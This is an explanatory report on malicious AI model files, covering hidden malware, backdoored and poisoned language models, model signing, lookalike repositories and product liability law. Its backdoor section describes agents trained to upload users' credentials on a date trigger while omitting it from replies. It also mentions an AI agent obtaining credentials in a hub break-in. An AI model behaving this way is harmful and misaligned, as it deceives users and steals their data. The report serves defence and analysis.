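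4,096 × 3 = 12,288 bytes, or 12 kilobytes

Researchers fitted 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte model by replacing 3,150 neurons and retraining the rest of the network. The model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. They uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, and none of 58 antivirus engines detected anything suspicious.

Small models can hold less hidden malware before their accuracy drops. Embedding a 3.4-megabyte program in MobileNet, a 13.6-megabyte model, reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 39.7%. VGG19, a 548-megabyte model, lost no measurable accuracy with 12.8 megabytes of malware inside. Modern language models are many times larger than VGG19.

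The safetensors loader would accept weights with malware hidden in them, because it checks that the numbers fill the file but doesn't check what they mean. But it could not start the malware. A second program on the victim's computer has to know which weights to read, put the pieces back together and run the result. An attacker who can already run that second program hardly needs the model to break in. The method is more useful for getting a large piece of malware past a company's network checks.

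A program hidden in a model's weights breaks if the weights are trained further or compressed, because both change the bytes that store it. The compression that usually accompanies conversion to GGUF would probably destroy it, but a user who runs the downloaded file unchanged gets no such protection.

### Weights trained to misbehave

A model's weights can also do harm without any malicious code in the file. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does something its trainer chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone trains a model to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in part of the training data, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model learns to agree with the user instead. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained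 model answers Lima unless the question begins with that phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to guess it to activate the backdoor.

As with a poisoned template, the harm depends on someone acting on the model's output, but there is no added sentence to read or delete.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built a backdoor for agents that can run commands. They started with about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant carries out programming tasks, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the date was before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant ran one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. Then they trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on both versions. The results for the larger one, on 1,000 new examples of each type, were:

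| Qwen3-8B | Correct command on ordinary requests | Malicious command in 2026 | Malicious command in earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on clean conversations only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on clean and poisoned conversations | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

A firm choosing between these models by their performance on ordinary requests would pick the poisoned one. In these tests, the backdoored models' replies also never mentioned the upload, because the models had been trained on replies that left it out. When the original model was shown the same command in a conversation, its replies mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

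The experiment used one command and one kind of trigger, so other harmful behaviours may be harder to train. But a date is a worrying trigger for a firm like the one in the photo-app case, because the attacker would only have to wait and the model would pass any test run before the chosen year.

Other experiments used different triggers and needed few examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, so there is no suspicious phrase to search for. Ninety poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs. By comparison, Pallakonda and colleagues saw no working backdoor with fewer than 750 examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, all trained from scratch. 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor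 at every size and 100 were not, though the backdoor only disrupted the model's output. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

These numbers don't establish a single threshold, but they are all small enough for an outsider to slip the examples into someone else's training data. A laboratory could then publish a backdoored model without knowing it. Someone who repackages a model could also unknowingly activate a hidden fault. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack in which the full-precision weights behave well and the malicious behaviour appears only after compression to GGUF. Testing the original would not reveal that behaviour, and it would be hard to decide whether the file is a defective product even if everyone agreed on the facts.

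Inspecting a file cannot rule out a backdoor because a backdoored model has the same tensors, in the same shapes, as a clean one. Only the values differ, and any further training also changes those. A scanner can check for a list of dangerous Python functions, but nobody has a similar list of values that cause malicious behavior, such as uploading passwords.

Some backdoors can be found with more work. When Pallakonda and colleagues ran their models with more randomness than usual, the smaller one attempted the upload on 1.3% of requests without the trigger, up from 0.3%. They also compared the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, but this requires the original training recipe, which a stranger on a hub is unlikely to supply. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that a trigger can be read from the weights, at least in models that someone has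 trained further. These methods may miss other kinds of backdoor, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean.

The most practical method in *SilentCall* checks each command before it runs, rather than inspecting the file. A small model screens for suspicious commands, and a larger one assesses whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of half a second. However, every malicious command was the same upload in a different conversation, so the perfect detection rate means less than it seems to.

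The photo app could use a much simpler check because it has only a few actions to control. Its own code could move unwanted pictures to a recoverable folder and never let the model delete anything permanently. The user could then recover the pictures whether the order to delete came from a template or from the weights.

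## Knowing who published a file and whether it was altered

Nobody can rule out a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights, so a firm also needs to know where a file came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. A file has integrity if its bytes have not changed since someone recorded them. It is authentic if the party named as its publisher published it. Its provenance is a record of how that party made it.

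A file can pass all these checks and still do harm. In the photo-app case, the customers' copies of the model may match the stranger's upload byte for byte, but that upload already contained the payload. The Mir2k account's models were authentic, because that account did publish them, but they contained hidden trojans. A laboratory can truthfully record that it trained a model on public web pages without knowing that an attacker wrote 250 of those pages to plant a backdoor.

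### Hashes and pinned versions

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The hash of the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one. If a downloaded file has the hash its author published, it is almost certainly the author's file.

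An attacker who takes over the author's account can replace both the file and its published hash. A firm is better protected if it records the hash of the version it tested and checks later downloads against its own record.

Pinning a download to a specific commit works in a similar way. Repositories on Hugging Face use Git, which saves each set of changes as a commit and calculates the commit's identifier from its contents. A loader normally fetches the latest version. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) recommends pinning a commit instead, using the "revision" setting. For sensitive systems, it advises scanning the repository and then copying it to storage that the firm controls.

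By pinning a version, the firm avoids later malicious changes to the file but also misses later corrections. If the version it tested already contained a payload, every customer gets that payload.

### How a model signature works

A digital signature ties a set of hashes to whoever signed them. The signer creates the signature with a private key that they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A model usually consists of several files, and one OMS signature covers them all.

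If the laboratory in the photo-app case used OMS, the process would go like this:

1. The laboratory's software calculates a hash for each file, including the settings and any custom model code.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. A firm downloads the model and the signature file, then checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the laboratory.
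5. The firm's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If someone has changed even one byte of a listed file, the check fails.

Step 4 works only if the firm knows whose signature to expect. A stranger can sign an altered copy with their own key, and that signature will also be valid. In the photo-app case, the firm knowingly chose a stranger's version, so it would not have expected the laboratory's signature to match. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that people who modify a model add their own signature and extend the record of its history. These additions would show the firm that the stranger had changed the model, but a dishonest stranger would leave the payload out of the record.

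Private keys are also a burden because their owners have to keep them secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this problem. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a developer can sign in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service then issues a certificate that links the signature to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log that allows additions but no deletions stores the certificate and signature. Users can check them against the log long after the certificate expires.

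The log also helps the laboratory, because a thief who signs a malicious model through its account leaves an entry that anyone can find. But somebody at the laboratory has to be watching the log, and the thief's model will pass the check until they notice the entry.

Signing cannot undo earlier tampering, so CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could change it before publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading it. CoSAI describes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model as "completely eliminated", but that is true only for users who require a signature and learn the signer's identity from somewhere other than the hub. Otherwise, the hub could remove the signature or substitute one from a similar-looking account.

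### Signatures that depend on the hub

Some designs give the hub a larger role in signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that automatically signed models as people uploaded them, using each uploader's Kaggle identity. Authors had nothing new to learn, which matters because many would never sign a model by hand.

Anyone who controlled the hub's login system could sign as any of its users. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an autonomous AI agent obtained several credentials, shows why users need a way to check signatures that does not depend on the hub alone. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software packages were clean, but users had to take its word for this. If developers had signed their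 models independently of the hub, users could have checked the files themselves.

OpenSSF also says that with automatic signing, users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a fake account. The signature would identify the account that uploaded the model, but users would still need to know which account belongs to Meta.

### Who signs models today

Some large publishers have started signing their models. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A "Signed" badge appears beside these models, including Nvidia's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that copy identifies Nvidia as the publisher but does not show that Meta approved the files.

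Nvidia instructs users to download the certificate for checking a model's signature from the same service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled the service could replace both the model and the certificate. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping the certificate from an earlier download and investigating if a later one differs.

IBM signs its Granite language models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists the certificate fingerprints that users should see during a successful check, so someone who gets a model from a hub can compare the fingerprints they see with those on IBM's own website. IBM used Sigstore up to version 4.2 and moved to conventional certificates with version 5.0. It still calls signing experimental and warns that changes may break existing checks. The October 2025 release of the main signing tool was also labelled as early ("alpha") software, even though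 its version number was already 1.1.1.

Model signing may spread slowly, as signing has in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits to software projects and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used Sigstore or a similar certificate-based method. A commit is a change to a program, not a finished product, so these figures don't apply directly to models. But developers have been able to sign commits for much longer than models, and most commits are still unsigned.

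### Provenance records and bills of materials

A signature does not show how a model was made. In a provenance claim, as CoSAI describes it, a named party attests that it made model X by following process P with inputs I. The process might be a training script, and the inputs might be an older model and a set of photographs.

A bill of materials is closer to a list of ingredients. ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a developer's post on the signing project's GitHub page, lists its contents as the model's components, its training datasets, the models it builds on and the software it depends on. For a photo-sorting model, the records might look like this:

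| Record | What it tells the firm | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who vouches for these exact files | The laboratory signed version 2 of the model |
| Provenance record | How the publisher made them | The laboratory trained version 1 further, using a named script and 40,000 photographs |
| Bill of materials | What the model contains and needs | Version 1, two photograph collections, PyTorch and an image library |

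A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers discover that someone poisoned one of the photograph collections, a firm can search its records for every product that uses a model trained on that collection. Without those records, the firm would have to ask each supplier, and some might not remember.

A signature on a bill of materials stops others from changing it, but its author can still leave out a dataset or lie. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting anyone they catch making a false claim. This may deter a laboratory with a reputation to lose, but it would hardly deter a stranger who can open another account.

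Compression also makes verification harder because it changes the weights' hashes. Sharif has proposed signing both the full-precision and the compressed weights, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal and not yet a standard. Even if the laboratory adopted it, the firm would still have no laboratory signature for a compressed version made by someone else.

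### Lookalike names

Most people choose a model by its name, so attackers can deceive them with a similar name without altering the original model. On Hugging Face, a full name consists of an account name and a model name, separated by a slash, and anyone can register an unused account name. *TypoSmart* (2025) gives the example of "qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased", which copies the name of a well-known Google model but replaces each g in "google" with a q.

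In 2025, researchers at two Chinese universities compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded. They found 1,574 models with names close enough to a popular one to look like squatting. This figure is widely quoted as a count of suspicious models, but only 10.4% of the 1,574, or about 164, had other suspicious or harmful characteristics, which is roughly one in 6,200 of the models compared. The researchers also found 302 account names that seemed to imitate other organisations, and saw explicit signs of malice in 4.8% of these, or about 14.

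The smaller numbers are better estimates of the danger, since a similar name is weak evidence of bad intent. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that developers routinely make small changes to a model's name to show its size or version. A search for near-identical spellings will therefore flag many legitimate models. It will also miss an attacker who adds a plausible ending such as "v2" or "fast". Similarly, the stranger in the photo-app case offered a "faster version" without using a spelling trick.

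### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, a repository from an account named Open-OSS posed as an OpenAI release, using a lookalike name and false signs of popularity. It stole personal information. OpenAI had launched the real model, Privacy Filter, in April to find and remove personal information in text, according to The Hacker News.

HiddenLayer, the security firm that found the attack, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The model card was copied from OpenAI's, but it also told users to run a script from the repository. The script faked loading a model, then called a function that switched off a security check and fetched a command from a public web page. The function's name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. On Windows, the command led to a program that collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets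 and screenshots. On other systems, the attack failed without a message.

Pinning would not have made this script safe, because the attacker could change the command on the web page at any time without changing the repository or its hashes. A signature would have helped only if OpenAI had signed the real model and users had known to look for that signature.

The 244,000 downloads and 667 likes took the repository to the top of Hugging Face's trending list, but HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence about the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but 244,000 in 18 hours is nearly four per second, and someone willing to create hundreds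 of fake accounts could also write a program to download the file repeatedly. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, which remains unknown.

The same firm found that another account had uploaded six more repositories two weeks earlier, with a script that did nearly the same thing. Both scripts were called "loader.py" but had different hashes, so anyone searching for exact copies of the first would have missed the second.

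### Abandoned account names

An attacker can sometimes get the exact name of a trusted account. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and then upload a malicious model under the original model's full name.

Suppose another company buys the laboratory in the photo-app case, moves its models to the buyer's account and deletes the laboratory's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new location, so apps that use those names keep working and their developers notice nothing. If an attacker then registers the laboratory's old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, the redirection stops and the apps download the attacker's file. If the laboratory had deleted its models instead, the apps would have failed first, which might have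 alerted someone.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through the service. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, then removed the payload. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names an attacker could claim.

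Google has since begun daily scans for models whose original account has disappeared, and it blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. A firm can protect itself by pinning its app to a specific commit of the model. The attacker's new repository would not contain that commit, so the download would fail, which is inconvenient but much safer than running the attacker's model.

### Using the records in a legal claim

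Hashes can help a court establish which file did the damage. In the photo-app case, an investigator could calculate the hash of the model on a customer's computer and compare it with the hashes of the laboratory's original and the stranger's copy. A match with the stranger's copy would be good evidence that the laboratory did not publish the harmful version. Proving that the payload erased the photographs would require further evidence from the computer.

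The exact version can matter as much as the name. Only people who downloaded a Mir2k model after the account replaced its chat template received the poisoned version. A firm that had recorded the commit could show which version it had used.

A signature can also help identify a defendant, because Sigstore's log links it to an account. However, the attacker may have stolen that account or opened it under a false name. The customers would probably find the firm that sold the app long before they found the attacker. The firm's bill of materials could then show where it got the model, and under EU law, whether a firm can identify its supplier can affect who has to pay.

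A signature can protect a laboratory from blame for a copy of its model that somebody else altered. But if the files already contained malicious code when the laboratory signed them, the signature is evidence that the laboratory published it. CoSAI therefore goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

The firm also has to preserve its evidence. A hub may take down a malicious repository along with its history, and a payload that erases a customer's disk may erase the model file too. The firm should keep a copy of every model it ships, with its hash and the commit it came from, somewhere the app cannot reach.

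## Whether a model file is a product in law

Suppose the customers in the photo-app case can show which file erased their data. The stranger has vanished, and the firm tested the model before using it, so a court might decide that the firm was careful enough. Under strict liability, the customers would not have to prove carelessness, but strict liability applies only to products. Whether the app is a product and whether the model file inside it is one are separate questions. If the file is also a product, rather than only information, the customers may also have a claim against a business that made it without having to prove that the business was at fault.

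### What the new EU directive covers

The EU's first product liability law, from 1985, covers movable goods and electricity and does not mention software. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, adds software to the list of products in Article 4(1), but its articles don't define "software".

Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, help judges interpret the law but do not create rules. Recital 13 of the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives operating systems, applications and AI systems as examples of software, and treats them the same whether they are on the customer's device or in the cloud. The same recital excludes information from the law, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software".

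The EU's Court of Justice had already distinguished information from products under the old law. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), it held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

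### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old law continued only for products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product released on that day. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed the gap. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) gives the uncorrected date because it was published two days before the correction.

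"Placing on the market" means first supplying a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The date is usually clear for a physical product such as a kettle, but for a program it is unclear from the articles whether each customer's copy has its own date or all copies share the date of the first release. If the photo app went on sale in November 2026, the old law might cover only its earliest customers under the first reading, or everyone who buys that version under the second.

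Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

At least two more member states have since finished transposing the directive. Slovakia has passed its act, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills.

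A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so customers in a country that misses the deadline have to use existing national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. Bulgaria's draft would cover products placed on the market after 8 December, even if parliament passes it later. Poland's draft keeps the old rules for products placed on the market before the new act takes effect, so a delay could leave some Polish customers without the new protection.

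Member states cannot each decide whether weights are software, because Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive, unless the directive allows them. The Court of Justice will have to settle the question, and it will probably not do so for several years.

### Weights as information

A safetensors file holds only data and does nothing until another program loads it and performs the calculations. On this view, it resembles a photograph or an e-book. Recital 16 offers some support by stating that "digital files as such are not products". The lawmakers made an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as designs for 3D printers, but not for AI models.

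Recital 13 includes AI systems, but a model may not count as one. The recital uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system provider, and that act's recitals treat a model as an essential part of an AI system that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

### Weights as software

The opposing argument is that weights function as software. A person reads an e-book and decides what to do with the information, but nobody reads weights. Weights determine how a computer processes a picture, and nobody would doubt that rules written by hand to do the same job were software.

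The need for another program is also weak evidence that weights are not a product. Python programs need the Python interpreter, and nearly every app needs an operating system. Digital manufacturing files also do nothing until a machine reads them, but lawmakers included them because a faulty design can hurt someone through the object it produces. Faulty weights can do damage through an app in much the same way. A defendant could reply that an express exception for one kind of file suggests that other kinds are excluded.

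Guides for businesses tend to assume that models are covered. Sirris' *EU product liability rules* lists machine learning models as products without giving reasons. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a car whose AI component causes a crash, where the model's developer would be liable alongside the carmaker unless the model was non-commercial open-source software. Neither helps much in predicting how a court would read recital 13.

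The case for treating weights as software seems stronger when a publisher supplies them for use in a program. The examples of information in recital 13 are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, and people don't use weights in those ways. But a court that took recital 16 literally could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

### Four kinds of file

The bare safetensors file is the hardest to classify, for the reasons above. It is also the least likely to damage a computer, since it could do so only through a backdoor in its weights.

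A pickle file is easier to classify as software, because it is a list of instructions that Python carries out. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which is how a pickle payload erases a disk. Harmless pickle files also consist of instructions, so the classification doesn't depend on whether the file is malicious.

If safetensors files are information, a laboratory that publishes the same weights in both formats would be in the awkward position of offering a product in the pickle file but not in the safetensors file. One could defend this distinction because only the pickle file can run a stranger's commands. But people download both files for the same purpose, and a judge may prefer a rule that does not depend on the file format.

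Recital 13's exclusion of "mere" source code probably does not cover custom model code. The phrase more plausibly means code supplied as text to study than code that a loader will run. A literal reading would exclude custom model code because Python files are source code, but it would also exempt the many other Python programs that publishers supply as source code.

A GGUF file with a chat template falls between the other two. Its weights raise the same problem as a safetensors file, but the template is a script that the template engine executes. The template can only assemble text, but it is still a program, just as a calculator app is software although it cannot delete anything. A claimant would have more trouble proving causation, since the app deleted the files only after the model had repeated the template's instruction.

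The finished photo app is a product under any interpretation. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it. The weights are therefore part of the app, even if they would be mere information on their own, and customers can sue the firm without proving that weights alone are a product. Whether weights alone are a product matters if customers also want to sue the model's maker, or if someone downloaded the model directly from a hub without an app.

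### An app that runs on the firm's servers

If the photo app's customers had to send their pictures to the firm's servers, the firm might argue that it sold a service, and the directive does not cover services as such. But the directive does cover software that people use over the internet, so a court would have to decide which of the two the firm had sold.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes classifying software by who primarily uses it. Software is a product if the provider makes it available to customers as a tool, but not if the provider uses it to deliver a service. A companion chatbot would clearly be a product under this test. The Institute calls the proposal tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

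Even if photo sorting counted as a service, the software behind it could be a product. The Institute relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which a hospital produced a defective liquid and another hospital run by the same Danish municipality used it in treating a patient. If the court extended that ruling to software, a firm that developed its own program to provide a service could be liable as the program's manufacturer. It is uncertain whether the ruling would apply when the program and the service are hard to separate.

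### The open-source exclusion

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to recital 14, offering such software in an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless this is done as part of a commercial activity. If a firm builds the software into a commercial product, recital 15 allows customers to hold the firm, but not the person who gave the software away, liable for defects in it.

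*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the directive as applying fully when open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are "integrated into revenue-generating products". This is right about the firm that integrates the model, but it would be wrong about a volunteer who published the model for free and did not know of the firm.

A model's publisher can argue that weights are not software or, if that fails, that they are open-source software released outside any business activity. The second argument depends on the licence and the circumstances of the release.

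### Licences that restrict use

Recital 14 describes licences that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve software whose source code is openly shared. Many open-weight licences grant fewer rights. Meta's Llama licences, for example, prohibit a list of uses and require companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out to request separate permission. Other licences allow only research. Publishers also commonly withhold the training code and data, so it is debatable whether they have shared the model's "source code".

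On a literal reading, a licence with restrictions like these does not qualify. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act do not count a licence as open-source if it allows only research or restricts use based on the number of users. The guidelines concern a different law, so courts need not follow them here. A clause that only forbids using the model for serious crimes is harder to judge. It limits the freedom to run the software, but it would be odd for a publisher to lose the exclusion by adding a safety condition.

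The licence may make little difference in practice. Under Article 4(7), a supplier makes a product available on the market only in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model under a restrictive licence has therefore not placed it on the market, and manufacturers who prove that they did not do so are exempt. A company that supplies a model commercially is covered even under the most permissive licence. The licence matters chiefly in doubtful cases, where a publisher wants to rely on recital 14's favourable treatment of open repositories.

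### When a free release is commercial

A free release can still be commercial. Article 4(7) covers products supplied "free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of products supplied as part of a sponsoring campaign. Under recital 14, software supplied in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. These invented examples, all free open-source releases, show how the test might work for models.

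| Who publishes the model | Commercial? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A student, as a hobby | No | There is no business behind the release |
| A non-profit research group | Probably not | Recital 14 treats supply by non-profits as outside business in principle |
| A company, to attract customers to its paid cloud service | Probably | The free model helps to sell something else |
| A company, as a by-product of research it doesn't sell | Unclear | Recital 14 protects open repositories, but the publisher is a business |
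| A website that collects users' personal data for advertising | Yes | Users pay with their data |

The third row matters most because companies publish many of the best-known open-weight models, but the directive doesn't settle it. Under the recitals of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, an intention to earn money through related services is a sign of commercial activity. If judges apply the same reasoning to the directive, a well-known laboratory like the one in the photo-app case could be strictly liable for a defective model it gave away, provided that weights count as software.

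The stranger who planted the payload probably wasn't running a business, so strict liability may not apply to the one person who meant to do harm. The customers lose little by this, because Article 2(4) preserves fault-based claims and planting malware is a very clear case of fault, though they would still have to find the stranger.

### Whether the exclusion is fair

The stated reason for the exclusion is to avoid hampering innovation and research. Another argument is practical. Someone who gives software away earns nothing from it to pay for compensation or insurance, and might stop publishing if every download carried a risk of being sued. A firm that builds the software into a product can test it and include the cost of insurance in the product's price.

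That reasoning works fairly well for the photo app's customers, who can still sue the firm. It leaves out the person who downloads a free model from a hub and opens it at home. They have suffered the same loss, but may have no one to sue except the hub and an anonymous uploader, whose fault they would need to prove. A free model can also reach as many people as a paid one.

Fernandez (2023) called for a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, to cover both commercial and non-commercial open-source AI. The paper, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, was written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, so someone harmed by open-source AI now has neither strict liability nor EU-wide help with proving fault.

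A compromise would be to protect only some free models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 proposal by Wong of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, to give developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, broad protection from liability when a third party misuses them. This suits malicious files poorly, because the damage depends on what the payload can reach, not on the model's purpose. A payload in a model that teaches spelling can erase as much as one in a model that writes software.

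The exclusion seems reasonable for volunteers. It is much harder to justify for a company that uses a free model to promote its paid services, and the directive's wording allows courts to deny it to such a company.

### American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so there is no single definition of a product. Courts often consult the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body. A Restatement is not binding unless a court adopts it. According to the European Law Institute, most states have adopted strict liability along the lines of the second Restatement. The third, from 1998, puts more emphasis on negligence and has not been widely accepted.

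Section 19 of the third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible goods. A downloaded model is not tangible, so a claimant would have to argue that it meets this test. The words "distributed commercially" would also tend to exclude a hobbyist's free upload, much as in Europe.

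The leading case on whether information is a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, partly because strict liability might discourage writers from sharing ideas. Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them because it saw the charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

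Model weights resemble the aeronautical chart discussed in *Winter* more than the mushroom book, because a computer uses them as a tool and nobody opens the file to learn the author's ideas. But *Winter* was not a software case, so its remark about software is not binding.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned whether an AI chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app, Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her main claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so there was no trial and no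 appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The *Garcia* distinction would help a claimant in a malware case, because a person whose disk has been wiped is complaining about what a file did to a computer, not about an opinion in the model's output. The chat-template variant is less clear because the harmful instruction consists of words, although they are addressed to a machine.

In litigation over social media's harm to young users, a federal judge in California decided in 2023 to examine each platform feature separately instead of asking whether a whole platform was a product. Under that method, the custom code in a model repository could be a product even if the weights were not. In 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable in *K.G.M.* for what the European Law Institute describes as "defective and/or negligent design". Because that verdict may rest on negligence, it does little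 to settle what a product is. *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by parents who allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide, was still undecided when the Institute wrote in June.

None of these cases concerned a downloaded model file or malicious code, and many similar claims have settled without a ruling on the product question. Legislation could resolve it sooner. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. It was still pending in June 2026. The American Law Institute is also drafting principles on civil liability for AI, and its advisers discussed a draft on distinguishing products from services in June 2026.

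### British law

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether downloaded software qualifies. In a 1996 dispute over a council's tax software, a Court of Appeal judge remarked that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. That distinction made some sense when software was sold on disks, but it would now exclude nearly every app and every model on a hub from the Act. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so another court could depart from it.

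The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Michot and Kristensen reported in May 2026 that it was consulting on reforms covering issues similar to those in the EU directive, and that the UK's rules had not changed. Northern Ireland is outside the EU but must still implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A customer in Belfast may therefore be able to treat the photo app as a product under the new rules, while one in Manchester would first have to persuade a court that a download counts as goods.

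## Defect, fault and causation when a third party planted the harm

If the photo app went on sale after 8 December 2026 and runs on customers' own computers, it counts as a product under the new EU directive, and customers can sue the firm that sold it without proving carelessness. Article 10 still requires them to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The firm can then rely on a short list of defences, which does not include a criminal having planted the payload.

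### Whether the app was defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 of the European Union's adopted text explains that the standard is what the public at large may expect, not what one customer expected. People who buy a program to sort their photographs don't expect it to delete the photographs. The firm's efforts to make the program safe, such as a year of testing, don't affect whether it is defective.

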